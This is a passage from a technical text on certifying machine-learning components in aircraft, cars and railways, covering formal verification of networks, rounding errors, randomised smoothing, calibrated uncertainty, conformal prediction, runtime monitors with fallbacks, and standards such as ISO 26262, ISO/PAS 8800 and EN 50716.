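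For more complicated scenes, engineers can put a second network in front of the first to generate the images. The competition's taxiing tasks use a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. The tools had to check whether the steering output stayed close to a simple linear formula. Nine tools settled all 60 tasks, proving 59 and finding a counterexample to the other. The proofs cover every image the generator can produce within the input ranges checked, but not real images it cannot produce, such as one with a vehicle on the taxiway if the training images never included one.

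A similar method works for sentences. One set of tasks uses medical questions and questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. Each question was reworded in several ways, and a language model turned every version into a list of numbers. The task is to prove that a small classifier gives the same correct answer everywhere in the smallest box containing those lists, or to find a counterexample. The two best tools settled all 1,080 tasks, 662 of them with counterexamples. This method partly solves the problem of defining closeness between a controller's phrases. However, a new wording may fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

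### Proofs and rounding

Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic with real numbers, but the aircraft's computer rounds. Suppose the landing aid reports a runway whenever

s = 1000 + a + b − 1000

is greater than zero, and that a and b both lie between 3 and 4. In exact arithmetic s lies between 6 and 8, so the aid provably always reports a runway. A computer that keeps three digits and adds from left to right rounds 1000 + a to 1000, and does the same after adding b. It gets s = 0 for every input in the region, so the aid never reports a runway.

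The engineers can prevent this by proving a stricter bound. If rounding changes the output by at most η anywhere in the region, it is enough to prove that s exceeds η in exact arithmetic. In the example, each of the first two additions can be wrong by up to 5, so η is 10. The exact calculation shows only that s is at least 6, which is less than 10, so the engineers would know their proof was insufficient. They have to calculate η for the inference model and for the order in which the aircraft's computer does the additions.

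Rounding affects the verifier too. Katz and colleagues used ordinary floating-point numbers because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. Their program measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded 10⁻⁶. They said these checks increased confidence in the results but left a guarantee for later work. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, can produce proofs that account for floating-point rounding when it runs on ordinary processors.

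The competition's organisers had to change their rules because of rounding. They had accepted counterexamples that lay slightly outside the permitted region, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. The 2026 rules required the input to lie exactly inside the region. If the network's output met the conditions for a violation only to within 10⁻⁴, the tool still earned its points, but the counterexample couldn't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the program that checks the outputs also rounds, so some borderline cases depend on the computer that runs them.

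### Bounds for models with random draws

If a model is random, engineers can treat its random numbers as extra inputs and prove a bound that holds for every draw. The competition included generators that produce a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance, using four noise values to vary the scene. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the tools had to determine whether the estimate stays close to the requested distance for all noise values in a small range. The best tools proved 8 of the 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12.

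Normally distributed noise has no largest value, so such a proof has to stop somewhere. The chance of a draw outside the proved range then limits the failure probability for any input in the region:

P( h(x, ω) ∉ A ) ≤ P( ω ∉ Ω ),

where Ω is the set of draws that the proof covers. For four independent noise values and a range of four standard deviations either way, the limit is about one in 4,000 per run. For six standard deviations it is about eight in a billion, although the wider range makes the proof harder.

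Dropout needs no such cut-off. If a hidden unit's output lies between 2 and 3 when the unit is on, its interval widens to 0 to 3 because dropout can switch it off. With many such units, the final interval may be too wide to be useful.

For a language model that samples its words, a bound that holds for every draw is usually impossible. At any temperature above zero, the sampling formula gives every token a probability above zero, so the model could produce any sentence. A designer can limit the possible outputs by removing unacceptable tokens before each draw, for example every runway number except those at the destination airport. The model could still output the wrong runway number from those that remain.

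Randomised smoothing adds randomness to a classifier on purpose in order to prove a bound. The program makes many copies of an image, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel, and returns the answer the network gives most often. Suppose the network answers "runway" on a noisy copy of x with probability at least p, where p is more than one half. The most frequent answer is then also "runway" for every image x′ with

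‖x′ − x‖ < σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. Changing the image from x to x′ shifts the noise distribution by ‖x′ − x‖/σ standard deviations. The probability of "runway" is then still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖x′ − x‖/σ), which is above one half within the stated distance.

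The method uses only the network's outputs, so it works for networks of any size, but the engineers have to estimate p by sampling. If the network labels all of 1,000 noisy copies "runway", p is at least 0.993 at 99.9% confidence, and the guaranteed distance is 2.46σ. If it gives that label to all of 10,000 copies, the distance rises only to 3.2σ. The guarantee covers every image within that distance, but with the same 99.9% confidence as the bound on p.

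This distance is small for large images. If σ is 10 brightness levels, using 1,000 noisy copies gives a distance of about 25. That allows one pixel to change by almost 25 levels, but if all the pixels in a million-pixel image change equally, each can change by only about 0.025. Brightening the whole image by one level is a change of size 1,000, far outside the guarantee. At ten images a second, the landing aid would also have to run its network 10,000 times a second. Its answer for the same image could still vary from run to run when the network's outputs for the noisy copies are almost evenly divided, unless it used the same noise patterns every time.

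### Use in certification

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, already lets developers of aircraft software use formal proof for some of the checks that would otherwise require reviews or tests. For machine learning, EASA mentions formal proof under IMP-06, the objective on converting the model. The first version of VNN-LIB, the language in which the competition's participants write properties, could not express a property that involved two networks or two uses of the same one. The new version can, so an applicant could ask whether the converted model stays within the tolerance τ of the trained model for every input in a region, or whether any two nearby inputs give nearby outputs.

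In April 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, published a joint technical report on formal methods for learning assurance. Collins also gave the competition three networks that estimate the remaining useful life of a component, such as a bearing or a hydraulic pump, from a series of sensor readings. In its description of the tasks, Collins calls checking correctness and robustness a crucial step in showing that a model has no unintended functions.

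The tasks include three types of property. For robustness, the tools vary 2 to 16 of the input values by 5% to 40% and check whether the estimate stays within limits. For monotonicity, they shift readings by 5% to 20% and check whether the estimate moves in the expected direction. The third type requires the estimate to lie in a given range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges. Seven tools settled all 62 tasks, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples.

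Sensor readings suit formal verification better than runway images do, because engineers know from physics how wear should affect the model's estimate and can specify that effect. An applicant whose model uses sensor readings could use proofs for much of the stability evidence that EASA requests under LM-12 and IMP-09. For the landing aid, proofs could cover variations in sensor noise and brightness around stored images, but the claim that it finds runways in new images would still depend on testing.

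## Uncertainty estimates, monitors and fallbacks in operation

Engineers finish most of their tests and proofs before an aircraft enters service, but the landing aid will still fail on some images. To prepare for these failures, designers can have the network output an uncertainty estimate with each set of corner positions, add a runtime monitor that checks the output before the aircraft uses it, and provide a simpler function that takes over when a check fails.

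### Calibration

Engineers can train a network to predict each corner coordinate and a standard deviation for it. These standard deviations are calibrated if they match the spread of the actual errors. If the errors are normally distributed, about 68% of the true coordinates should lie within one predicted standard deviation of the predicted value, and 95% within 1.96.

The cost function used in training can encourage this. Write y for the true coordinate, μ for the predicted one and σ for the predicted standard deviation. A common choice is

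(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ln σ.

The first term becomes large when σ is small and the prediction is wrong, and the second term grows with σ. If the squared error on one kind of image averages e², the loss is lowest at σ = e, so training moves the predicted standard deviation towards the actual size of the errors.

If a calibrated network gives the same standard deviation for every image, the figure may be right on average, but an autopilot can't use it to tell a clear image from a hazy one. Engineers therefore want predictions to be sharp as well as calibrated, with a spread as small as each image allows.

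Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network in this way on about 10,000 runway images. On validation images its average error was 0.8 pixels, and it typically predicted a standard deviation of about one pixel. The real errors were slightly larger than the predicted standard deviations implied, so they suggest increasing every standard deviation by about 20% for safety-critical use.

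That correction matters most for rare errors. If the real standard deviation is 1.2 times the predicted one, an interval meant to contain 95% of errors contains 90%. Errors should exceed a protection level of 5.33 predicted standard deviations once in ten million cases, but would exceed it about 90 times as often even if they were exactly normally distributed.

Other equipment also relies on the predicted spread. According to *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026), a landing system that combines camera positions with other sensors needs a well-calibrated uncertainty estimate with every camera update. The usual tool for combining them, a Kalman filter, gives more weight to sources with smaller standard deviations. If the inertial sensors have a standard deviation of 4 m and the camera system reports one of 1 m, the filter gives the camera 94% of the weight, so a camera position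 that is 10 m out moves the combined position by 9.4 m. If the camera system had reported a standard deviation of 10 m, the combined position would have moved by only 1.4 m.

Valentin and colleagues warn that the network can be expected to be calibrated only on images to which it generalises well. On unfamiliar images, the network may be badly wrong and still predict a small spread.

### Split conformal prediction

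A normal distribution is also a doubtful description of a network that sometimes mistakes a road for a runway. Conformal prediction avoids assuming any particular distribution by counting errors on images with known answers. In the simplest version, split conformal prediction, the engineers:

1. train the network and freeze it;
2. collect 999 calibration images that played no part in training;
3. score each image by the largest distance between a predicted corner and the true one;
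4. sort the scores and, for an error allowance of 1%, take the 990th smallest as the threshold q;
5. draw a circle of radius q around each predicted corner in every new image.

With n calibration images and an allowance of α, the threshold is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 999 images and an allowance of 1%, this is the 990th score. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It has a 1% probability of being in the last ten places, so all four true corners lie inside their circles with a probability of at least 99%.

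A smaller allowance α requires more calibration images. The rank can't be greater than the number of images, n, so n must be at least 1/α − 1. For an allowance of 10⁻⁵, the engineers need at least 99,999 calibration images. With fewer, the required score would rank above the largest one they have, and the only safe threshold is infinite.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. With one particular set of 999 images, the real failure rate could easily be between 0.5% and 1.7%. With 99,999 cases and an allowance of 10⁻⁵, the threshold is the largest score, and there is a 37% chance that the real failure rate exceeds the allowance. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300,000 cases, the same number that the zero-failure rule requires. Conformal prediction therefore doesn't reduce the number of cases needed to measure rare failures.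 It does give the size of the error that the limit covers, but that size may be too large to be useful.

The guarantee is an average over inputs. If 2% of images show snow, the aid could fail on half of those images, and no others, and still meet a 1% allowance. Engineers can set a separate threshold for snow, but this requires at least 99 snow images for a 1% allowance and 99,999 for 10⁻⁵.

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to an earlier step in a landing system, where one network draws a box around the runway and a second looks for the corners inside it. The box must contain the whole runway, or the second network may miss a corner. The two detectors tested scored 97% and 98% on a standard measure that requires the predicted and true boxes to overlap enough. When a box also had to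 contain the whole runway to count as correct, the scores fell to 0.8% and 1.3%.

They then used conformal prediction to move the sides of each box outward. With an error allowance of 30%, the average margin was 7 to 12 pixels, depending on the detector and the type of correction, and the boxes contained the whole runway in 73.9–77.1% of cases. The stricter scores rose to 53–57%. Coverage exceeded the required 70%, probably because the allowance was split equally among the four sides, which is a cautious method.

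An allowance of 30% is enough to show how the method works but is far from a certification target. An allowance of 10⁻⁵, divided between four sides, would require 399,999 calibration images to give a finite margin. Even if all 2,315 images in the test set had been used for calibration, the smallest allowance with a finite margin would have been 0.17%.

### Images from the same flight

The counting argument requires exchangeable data, meaning that the calibration images and the new one would have been just as likely to arrive in any other order. Successive images from one flight are not exchangeable because each closely resembles the one before. This resemblance also makes errors persist from image to image.

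Suppose the 999 calibration images come from ten approaches, with about 100 images from each, and that the score depends mostly on how hazy the approach was. The 100 or so largest scores then all come from the haziest approach, and the 990th smallest is one of them. A new approach has a one-in-eleven chance of being hazier than all ten. If it is, nearly every image will have a corner outside its circle. The overall failure rate is therefore about 9% instead of 1%, with the failures concentrated in these hazier approaches.

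Engineers can avoid this problem by taking one score per approach, such as its largest corner error, but they then need 999 approaches to get 999 calibration cases. If the errors depend mainly on the runway, they may need 999 runways. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) kept each runway's images together when they divided their data for developing a runway detector, because images of the same runway were too similar to split at random. This left 1,458 validation images but only five validation runways.

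### Checking the output against the runway's shape

Software can detect some wrong outputs without having the correct ones to compare them with. The left edge of a runway can't cross the right edge, and an aircraft can't move 300 metres sideways in a tenth of a second. Valentin and colleagues use a stricter check, adapted from satellite receivers that compare signals from more satellites than they need. The software finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four predicted runway corners, then calculates where the corners of a runway of the known size would appear from there. It measures the distances between the predicted and calculated corners in units of the predicted standard deviations.

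The four corners supply eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation have six, which leaves two degrees of freedom. If the errors are normally distributed and calibrated, the sum of the squared differences exceeds a threshold T with probability exp(−T/2). At T = 13.8, the check gives a false alarm on one image in 1,000, or nearly two in an approach of 1,800 images. Raising T to 28.8 reduces this to about one in every 1,000 approaches but lets larger errors pass. If the real standard deviations are 1.2 times the predicted ones, the lower threshold gives eight times as many false alarms.

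In one example from Valentin and colleagues, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position could explain both the correct near corners and the wrong far ones, so the check rejected the output. They then shifted the predicted far corners by the same distance in all the validation images, and the check's results were clearly separate from those for the unaltered predictions. These were artificial errors of one kind and size, so the test doesn't show what share of the network's own failures the check would catch.

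The check can't detect errors that look like a different aircraft position. If the network finds all four corners on a parallel runway of the same size, the corners form the right shape, but the calculated position is wrong by the distance between the runways. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check works less well as the corner errors become more correlated, and that it can't detect perfectly correlated errors.

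A follow-up calculates how large an undetected error could be. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, extend the protection level from satellite navigation to all six numbers that describe the aircraft's position and orientation. If the level exceeds the alert limit, the system becomes unavailable and the aircraft relies on secondary instruments. To allow for undetected faults, they list fault hypotheses H, such as one wrong corner, and choose the smallest ℓ for which

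Σ P(H) · P( error > ℓ and no alarm | H ) ≤ I − P₀.

Here, I is the permitted integrity risk, and P₀ is the probability of fault combinations that the system does not check for. Suppose a single corner is wrong on one image in 1,000, and the risk allowed for this fault is 10⁻⁷. The level ℓ must then be large enough that at most one in 10,000 such faults both escapes detection and moves the position by more than ℓ.

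Without assumptions about possible faults, the protection level would be infinite, because some corner errors shift the position without producing a measurable difference. The protection level therefore depends on the list of faults and their probabilities. One of these probabilities is again that of a rare event, in which a single misleading scene displaces all four corners.

### Detecting inputs outside the domain

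A bound that holds within the operational design domain is of little use if nobody detects when the aircraft leaves that domain. Under SA-01-3, EASA expects applicants to monitor for inputs outside the domain and to provide functions that maintain the intended behaviour or at least keep operation safe. Monitoring is fairly simple when the inputs are a few sensor readings, but much harder when they are images. For images, EASA suggests a separate detector for data unlike those used in development.

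Dario and colleagues, from Thales and French research institutes, tested three kinds of monitor on a runway detector trained with synthetic images. The first uses other sensors to check that the aircraft is inside the system's intended approach cone, for example between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and rolled by no more than 10 degrees. The second measures image properties such as brightness and saturation, and rejects values that were extreme among the training images. The third examines values computed inside the network, and rejects combinations outside the ranges recorded when the network's output was correct.

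The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were new to the network. The detector made an error on 20.2% of the images, partly because the test required a close match between the predicted and true boxes. The percentages in this table follow from these results.

| Monitor | Wrong outputs missed | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 20.2% |
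| Approach cone | 77% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 80% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Numbers inside the network | 80% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 52% | 39% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors nearly halve the number of wrong outputs that reach the rest of the aircraft, from 20.2% to 10.5% of all images, but they also wrongly reject 31.1% of all images. The error rate among the images the system accepts hardly changes. Rejecting images at random would leave that rate at 20.2%, and the approach-cone and image-property monitors do only slightly better.

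The image-property monitor has more effect when the images are damaged. Dario and colleagues added brightness, blur, fog or noise at three levels of severity. With the mildest noise, the monitor missed none of the network's errors, but it rejected nearly every image, including the 68% that the network still got right. With a medium level of one kind of blur, it missed 85% of the errors. They conclude that availability is too low for safety-critical systems. The monitors were deliberately simple, so these figures don't represent the best that such methods can do, but they show why a miss rate must be reported with a false-alarm rate.

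### Switching to a simpler function

When a monitor rejects an output, the aircraft needs a fallback. In the Simplex arrangement, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, a complex controller normally operates the system and a simple, well-understood one stands by. A decision module monitors the system's state and switches control to the simple controller before the state leaves the region from which that controller can recover. ASTM F3269, a standard practice from ASTM International, applies the same idea to aircraft under the name run-time assurance. It calls for a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions around a complex function that developers could not fully assure by conventional means.

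Most of the safety argument then rests on the monitor, the switch and the fallback, so these parts need the most rigorous development. A rule that checks altitude and bank angle suits the monitoring role well, but a monitor that learns from training images does not, because engineers would have to answer the same questions about it as about the network. Dario and colleagues note that most monitors of the operational design domain follow explicit rules, so engineers can verify and certify them.

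The system also has to switch to the fallback early enough for the fallback to work. Suppose the fallback for the landing aid is an automatic climb. An aircraft flying at 70 metres per second down a three-degree slope descends at about 3.7 metres per second. If the monitor takes two seconds to detect a wrong position and the aircraft loses another 15 metres before it starts to climb, the aircraft will touch the ground unless the fault begins at least 22 metres above it. If the monitor waited for 73 wrong images in a row, like the slow filter considered earlier, the minimum height would be about 42 metres. For faults that begin below the minimum height, the design needs another protection, such as inertial guidance that can complete the landing.

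### Failures that also blind the monitor

Designers often calculate the combined failure rate by multiplication. If the model fails 10⁻³ times an hour and the monitor misses 1% of failures, wrong outputs get through at a rate of

10⁻³ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ per hour.

This is correct if 1% is the miss rate for the failures the model really has. The mistake is to measure the monitor separately, for instance on artificial faults, and assume that the result carries over. Low sun on a wet runway may both confuse the network and make the image look ordinary to the monitor. Let c be the share of model failures whose cause also blinds the monitor, and m the miss rate for the rest. The combined rate is

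λ [ c + (1 − c) m ],

where λ is the model's own failure rate.

| Share of failures that blind the monitor | Rate at m = 1% | Rate at m = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ per hour | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ per hour |
| 1% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 50% | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

If half the failures also prevent the monitor from detecting them, the combined failure rate is about 50 times what it would be if the failures were independent. Making the monitor ten times better at catching the other half barely lowers that rate.

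To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of a model's failures overall, engineers need about 300 independent failures, all of which the monitor catches. At 10⁻³ failures an hour, collecting them would take about 300,000 operating hours. Engineers can produce failures faster by searching for difficult images in simulation, but they then have to show that these failures have the same causes as those in service.

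The same problem arises when designers duplicate the network. Under SA-01-9, EASA warns that applicants who use redundant items should check carefully that they achieve the expected improvement, for example by confirming that items meant to be independent have uncorrelated errors. Two networks may be trained on the same images, none of which show snow. They would then fail together more often than if their errors were independent, as the separately written programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

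Zouzou and colleagues compared their two detectors image by image and found no clear correlation in how well the predicted boxes overlapped the true ones. This is mildly encouraging, since both detectors learned from the same data. However, the comparison mostly covered good predictions that differed slightly, and two networks with unrelated small errors can still mistake the same road for a runway. A second channel that uses different physics, such as satellite navigation, which low sun does not affect, gives a better reason to expect independence.

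### Whether an envelope makes the model's errors irrelevant

Supporters of run-time assurance can argue that the model's error distribution does not matter for safety if the monitor and fallback keep the system inside a safe envelope whatever the model does. Even random outputs would then not cause an accident, and certification could concentrate on the conventional parts of the system.

A safety envelope works when conventional instruments can measure the quantity that has to stay within limits. For example, ordinary software can cap the commanded bank angle at five degrees near the ground, whatever the neural network outputs. The envelope also has to cover behaviour over time, because a network that alternated between five degrees left and five degrees right would stay within the cap but make the aircraft hard to control.

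For the landing aid's position, the argument is much weaker. Suppose a satellite receiver's position error is never more than 35 metres, and a monitor rejects any camera position more than 35 metres from the receiver's. Any accepted camera position is then guaranteed to be within 70 metres of the truth, but the runway is only 45 metres wide. Tightening the monitor to five metres would reduce the guaranteed error only to 40 metres, and would reject many correct camera positions because of receiver error. If the receiver were accurate enough to give a useful error bound, the aircraft would hardly need the camera. Within the 70-metre bound, safety still depends on how often the network is wrong and by how much.

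The model's errors also determine how often the fallback is used, and the fallback has its own risks. A climb close to the ground adds work for the crew and brings the aircraft back into traffic. Let u be the probability per approach that a dangerous error escapes the monitor, s the probability of a switch, and r the probability that a switch leads to an accident. The risk per approach is then at most about

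u + s × r.

Suppose r is 10⁻⁵. A relaxed monitor misses dangerous errors on one approach in a million and causes a switch on one in 1,000, for a total risk of 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ per approach. A stricter monitor misses half as many dangerous errors but causes a switch on one approach in 20, for a total of 1.0 × 10⁻⁶. With the stricter monitor, the airline would have fifty times as many interrupted landings and almost no gain in safety.

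Crews may also come to distrust a system that often raises false alarms. If the network fails on one approach in 100,000 and the monitor raises a false alarm on one in 100, about 999 of every 1,000 alarms are false. Designers can require several seconds of consistent outputs before the network takes over again, which prevents rapid switching back and forth when a measurement is close to the threshold. The aircraft then spends longer on the fallback, which must be good enough for this longer use.

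### Monitoring in service

EASA adds two objectives for the period after approval. Under SA-02, applicants identify which data to record so they can detect worsening trends and check whether assumptions about the operational design domain still hold. Under SA-03, they define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods for those checks. EASA suggests updating the original safety assessment with in-service data to see whether safety margins have shrunk.

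The methods are less settled than the objectives. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a conference paper from the University of the Witwatersrand, finds that practical guidance for the operational phase is still vague or left to developers and operators. EASA expects good practice to emerge from experience.

One of the main things to monitor is drift, a change over time in the inputs or in how they relate to the correct outputs. For example, an airport may replace its runway lights, or camera lenses may become scratched. Either can make the original test results, and any conformal threshold based on them, out of date.

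The failure rate itself reveals drift slowly. Suppose a fleet of 100 aircraft makes 182,500 approaches a year and the landing aid fails on one in 100,000. Engineers should then expect an average of 1.8 failures a year. If they investigate whenever they find five or more in a year, they will start a needless investigation in about 4% of years. If the failure rate triples, they will have only a 64% chance of noticing within a year.

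Engineers can get an earlier warning from measurements available on every approach, such as image brightness, the number of rejected outputs, or the sum of squared differences in the geometric check. When everything is normal, that sum averages 2, with a standard deviation of 2. Even if each approach supplies only ten independent values, the fleet provides 5,000 a day, enough to detect an increase from 2.0 to 2.1 within about a day. Such an increase shows that something has changed, but not by how much the rate of rare failures has shifted.

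If aircraft store images only when the monitor raises an alarm, the recordings will contain none of the failures that the monitor missed. Engineers therefore also need images from a random sample of ordinary approaches. They also need a way to find the aircraft's true positions afterwards, for instance by combining satellite and inertial data with the known touchdown point.

### After retraining

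The natural response to drift is to add new images and retrain the network. As after any repair, engineers then have to restart testing for the certified bound, on approaches not used in the retraining. The other protections may also need new evidence, because they were based on the old network. Its scores were used to set the conformal threshold, its errors to correct its standard deviations, and its internal values to set the normal ranges for any monitor that checks them. The new network may also fail on different images, so the measured miss rate of even an unchanged monitor may be wrong.

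If the fleet has stored all the images from 300,000 approaches with known positions, engineers can replay them through the new network and apply the zero-failure rule without waiting another 20 months. Storing the images takes about 540 terabytes, at one megabyte per image and 1,800 images per approach. The recordings should represent current conditions, so if drift prompted the retraining, many of the older ones may no longer qualify.

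Replay also works only if the network's output did not affect the images the camera recorded, as when an aid runs with its display hidden from the crew. For a network that steers the aircraft, engineers would need new flights or a simulation that generates the images the new version would have received.

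## Road, rail and medical-device rules

Cars, trains and medical devices can also contain trained networks whose mistakes could injure people. The rules for them differ on whether outputs must be repeatable, whether a statistical bound counts as evidence, and who checks that evidence.

### Road vehicles

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) splits the safety of car electronics across three documents. ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a programming mistake. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily people can avoid that harm. These ratings determine a level from A to D, with D the most demanding. At level D, random hardware failures should violate a safety goal fewer than 10⁻⁸ times per hour. As in aviation, software gets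 a level but no target failure rate.

A car's camera and software can both work as designed and still mistake a pale lorry for the sky. ISO 21448 (2022) covers such cases. It calls the weakness a "functional insufficiency" and the circumstances that expose it, here a pale lorry against a bright sky, a "triggering condition". The errors of a frozen network fit these terms much better than they fit aviation's division into failures and development errors.

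The third document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to AI. It explains that uses of AI vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Each manufacturer instead writes an assurance argument, a structured case that connects its safety claims to evidence. The specification has guidance on combining numerical targets with qualitative reasoning in that argument. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026, but the 2024 edition is still the published one.

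Neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 has a general rule that identical inputs must give identical outputs, although repeatable software is much easier to test under either. A manufacturer can use a statistical bound as part of its safety argument. In the European Union, a type-approval authority examines the evidence before the vehicle goes on sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal road-safety agency can investigate and order a recall afterwards.

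### Arguing a residual risk from driving data and simulation

European Union Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles gives an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on existing accident data. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. Under the zero-failure rule, showing this rate by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death. A test fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would need more than eight years.

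Manufacturers therefore divide the risk into scenarios and each scenario into factors. For a pedestrian who steps in front of the car, the number of deaths per hour is

R = λ × p_f × p_c × p_d.

| Factor | Where the figure comes from | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| λ, how often a pedestrian steps out | Recorded driving | Once in 1,000 hours |
| p_f, the chance that the car fails to brake in time | Simulation and track tests | To be shown |
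| p_c, the chance that nobody else prevents the collision | Driving and accident studies | 1/2 |
| p_d, the chance that the collision is fatal | Accident records | 1/10 |

If the manufacturer gives this scenario a tenth of the total target, R may be at most 10⁻⁸, and p_f at most 2 × 10⁻⁴. Showing that p_f meets this limit at 95% confidence takes about 15,000 independent simulated encounters without a failure, which a computer cluster can run in a few days. The engineers also need enough driving data to measure λ. If they record ten encounters in 10,000 hours, the true rate could be 70% higher than the measured one. With 100 encounters in 100,000 hours, it could be about 18% higher.

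Multiplying average values can underestimate the risk when one cause affects several factors. Suppose a fifth of the encounters and all the braking failures happen at night, so that p_f is 10⁻³ at night and zero by day. Suppose also that p_c is 0.9 at night and 0.4 by day, because people see less in the dark. The averages are still 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 1/2, but the real risk is 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, nearly twice the limit. The engineers can avoid this error by calculating the risk separately for day and night.

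Scenarios that nobody has thought of are a harder problem. Under ISO 21448, engineers try to reduce both known and unknown hazardous scenarios, but they can only simulate the known ones and have to find the others by driving. If they find no new kind of hazard in 300,000 hours of driving, new kinds occur less than once in 100,000 hours, at 95% confidence. If the car failed every time one occurred, and one failure in 20 were fatal, as in the pedestrian example, the risk could be as high as 5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, five times the entire target.

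Reducing that figure to 10⁻⁸ would take 15 million hours of driving without a new kind of hazard, half as many as the direct test. A manufacturer with a million customers who each drive an hour a day could collect those hours in about two weeks. No airline or aircraft manufacturer has data on that scale. However, someone still has to recognise the new hazards in the recordings.

The networks themselves may also fall well short of the required p_f. *Can we reconcile safety objectives with machine learning performances?* (2022) concluded from one railway example and one automotive example that machine learning was far from the performance that safety objectives require. It examined remedies that aviation engineers also use, including monitors, different networks in parallel, and combinations of successive images.

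### Railways

EN 50716, published by the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC) as *Railway Applications* (2023), is replacing EN 50128 as the European standard for railway software. Member countries have until 30 October 2026 to withdraw national standards that conflict with EN 50716.

Railway software has five integrity levels: Basic Integrity and safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4, with SIL 4 the most demanding. For each level, the standard grades techniques from "mandatory" to "not recommended". The old standard graded AI used for correcting faults as "not recommended". EN 50716 has a broader entry that covers AI and machine learning. It makes no recommendation for or against them at Basic Integrity and grades them "not recommended" at SIL 1 to 4.

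Developers may still use a technique rated "not recommended" if they record their reasons in the software quality plan or a related document. An assessor then judges whether the software is fit for its purpose. For conventional software, the standard lists approved combinations of techniques, which the assessor must accept if the developers have applied them correctly. Developers who use machine learning in a safety function have no such protection and depend on the assessor's judgement.

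CENELEC bases its caution on four problems that it considers unsolved:

- making sure that the training data are complete and accurate enough;
- verifying trained software whose structure nobody can analyse;
- checking that the network has learned the right function;
- preventing tiny changes in an image from changing the answer.

The CENELEC standard does not include outputs that vary from run to run among the problems it lists. It addresses the first problem in statistical terms, requiring training data that make it "sufficiently unlikely" that a situation missing from the data will occur in service. But CENELEC gives no figure for "sufficiently" and still treats every software fault as systematic, so a developer who has a bound on the error rate has no agreed way to use it.

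The standard also states that industry uses machine learning only in applications that do not need rigorous software verification. This was too sweeping even in 2023, when hundreds of medical devices with AI were already on the American market.

A draft amendment, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), would add guidance on AI tools, including generative ones, but no new technical requirements. Comments closed on 26 June 2026, and CENELEC lists publication for April 2027. According to CENELEC's summary of its plans, the working group wants to clarify that the table of techniques applies mainly to the design of safety-related functions and not strictly to support tools. A programmer could then use a language model to draft code without the "not recommended" grade applying, although the existing rules for tools would still apply.

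National authorities decide whether a railway system may enter service. The French authority, EPSF, published its first thoughts on machine learning in *Artificial intelligence* (2023). It considers how it might authorise frozen models in safety-critical applications, but says it has no expertise in machine learning. An applicant with a sophisticated statistical argument may therefore have to find, or help train, someone able to check it.

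### Finding railway signals with a statistical bound

Drivers on high-speed lines can read signals on a display in the cab. Equipping every secondary line this way would cost too much, so researchers, including some from the French railway company SNCF, have studied cameras that could help drivers find lineside signals. For *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023), Andéol, Fel and colleagues took 3,414 images from videos of 41 French lines and marked 3,508 signals in them. They used conformal prediction to enlarge the boxes that three detectors drew around the signals, allowing a 10% error rate.

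The first method's guarantee covered only the signals that the detector found, not those it missed. On test images, the enlarged boxes contained the whole signal in 92–100% of cases. The detector YOLOv5m needed the smallest enlargement, partly because it reported few signals and located those few accurately. If a detector finds 60% of signals and 93% of its boxes contain the whole signal, only 56% of all signals end up inside a box.

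The second method counted missed signals as errors. For two of the detectors, as the team first obtained them, no enlargement could meet the 10% allowance, because when a detector outputs no box for an image, there is nothing to enlarge. The third detector, DiffusionDet, met the allowance, but the result depended heavily on the definition of an error.

| What the guarantee limits to 10% | Growth in the width and height of DiffusionDet's boxes |
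|---|---|
| Share of images in which the boxes fully cover too few signals (less than 75%) | About 9.8 times |
| Average share of signals not fully covered | About 3.2 times |
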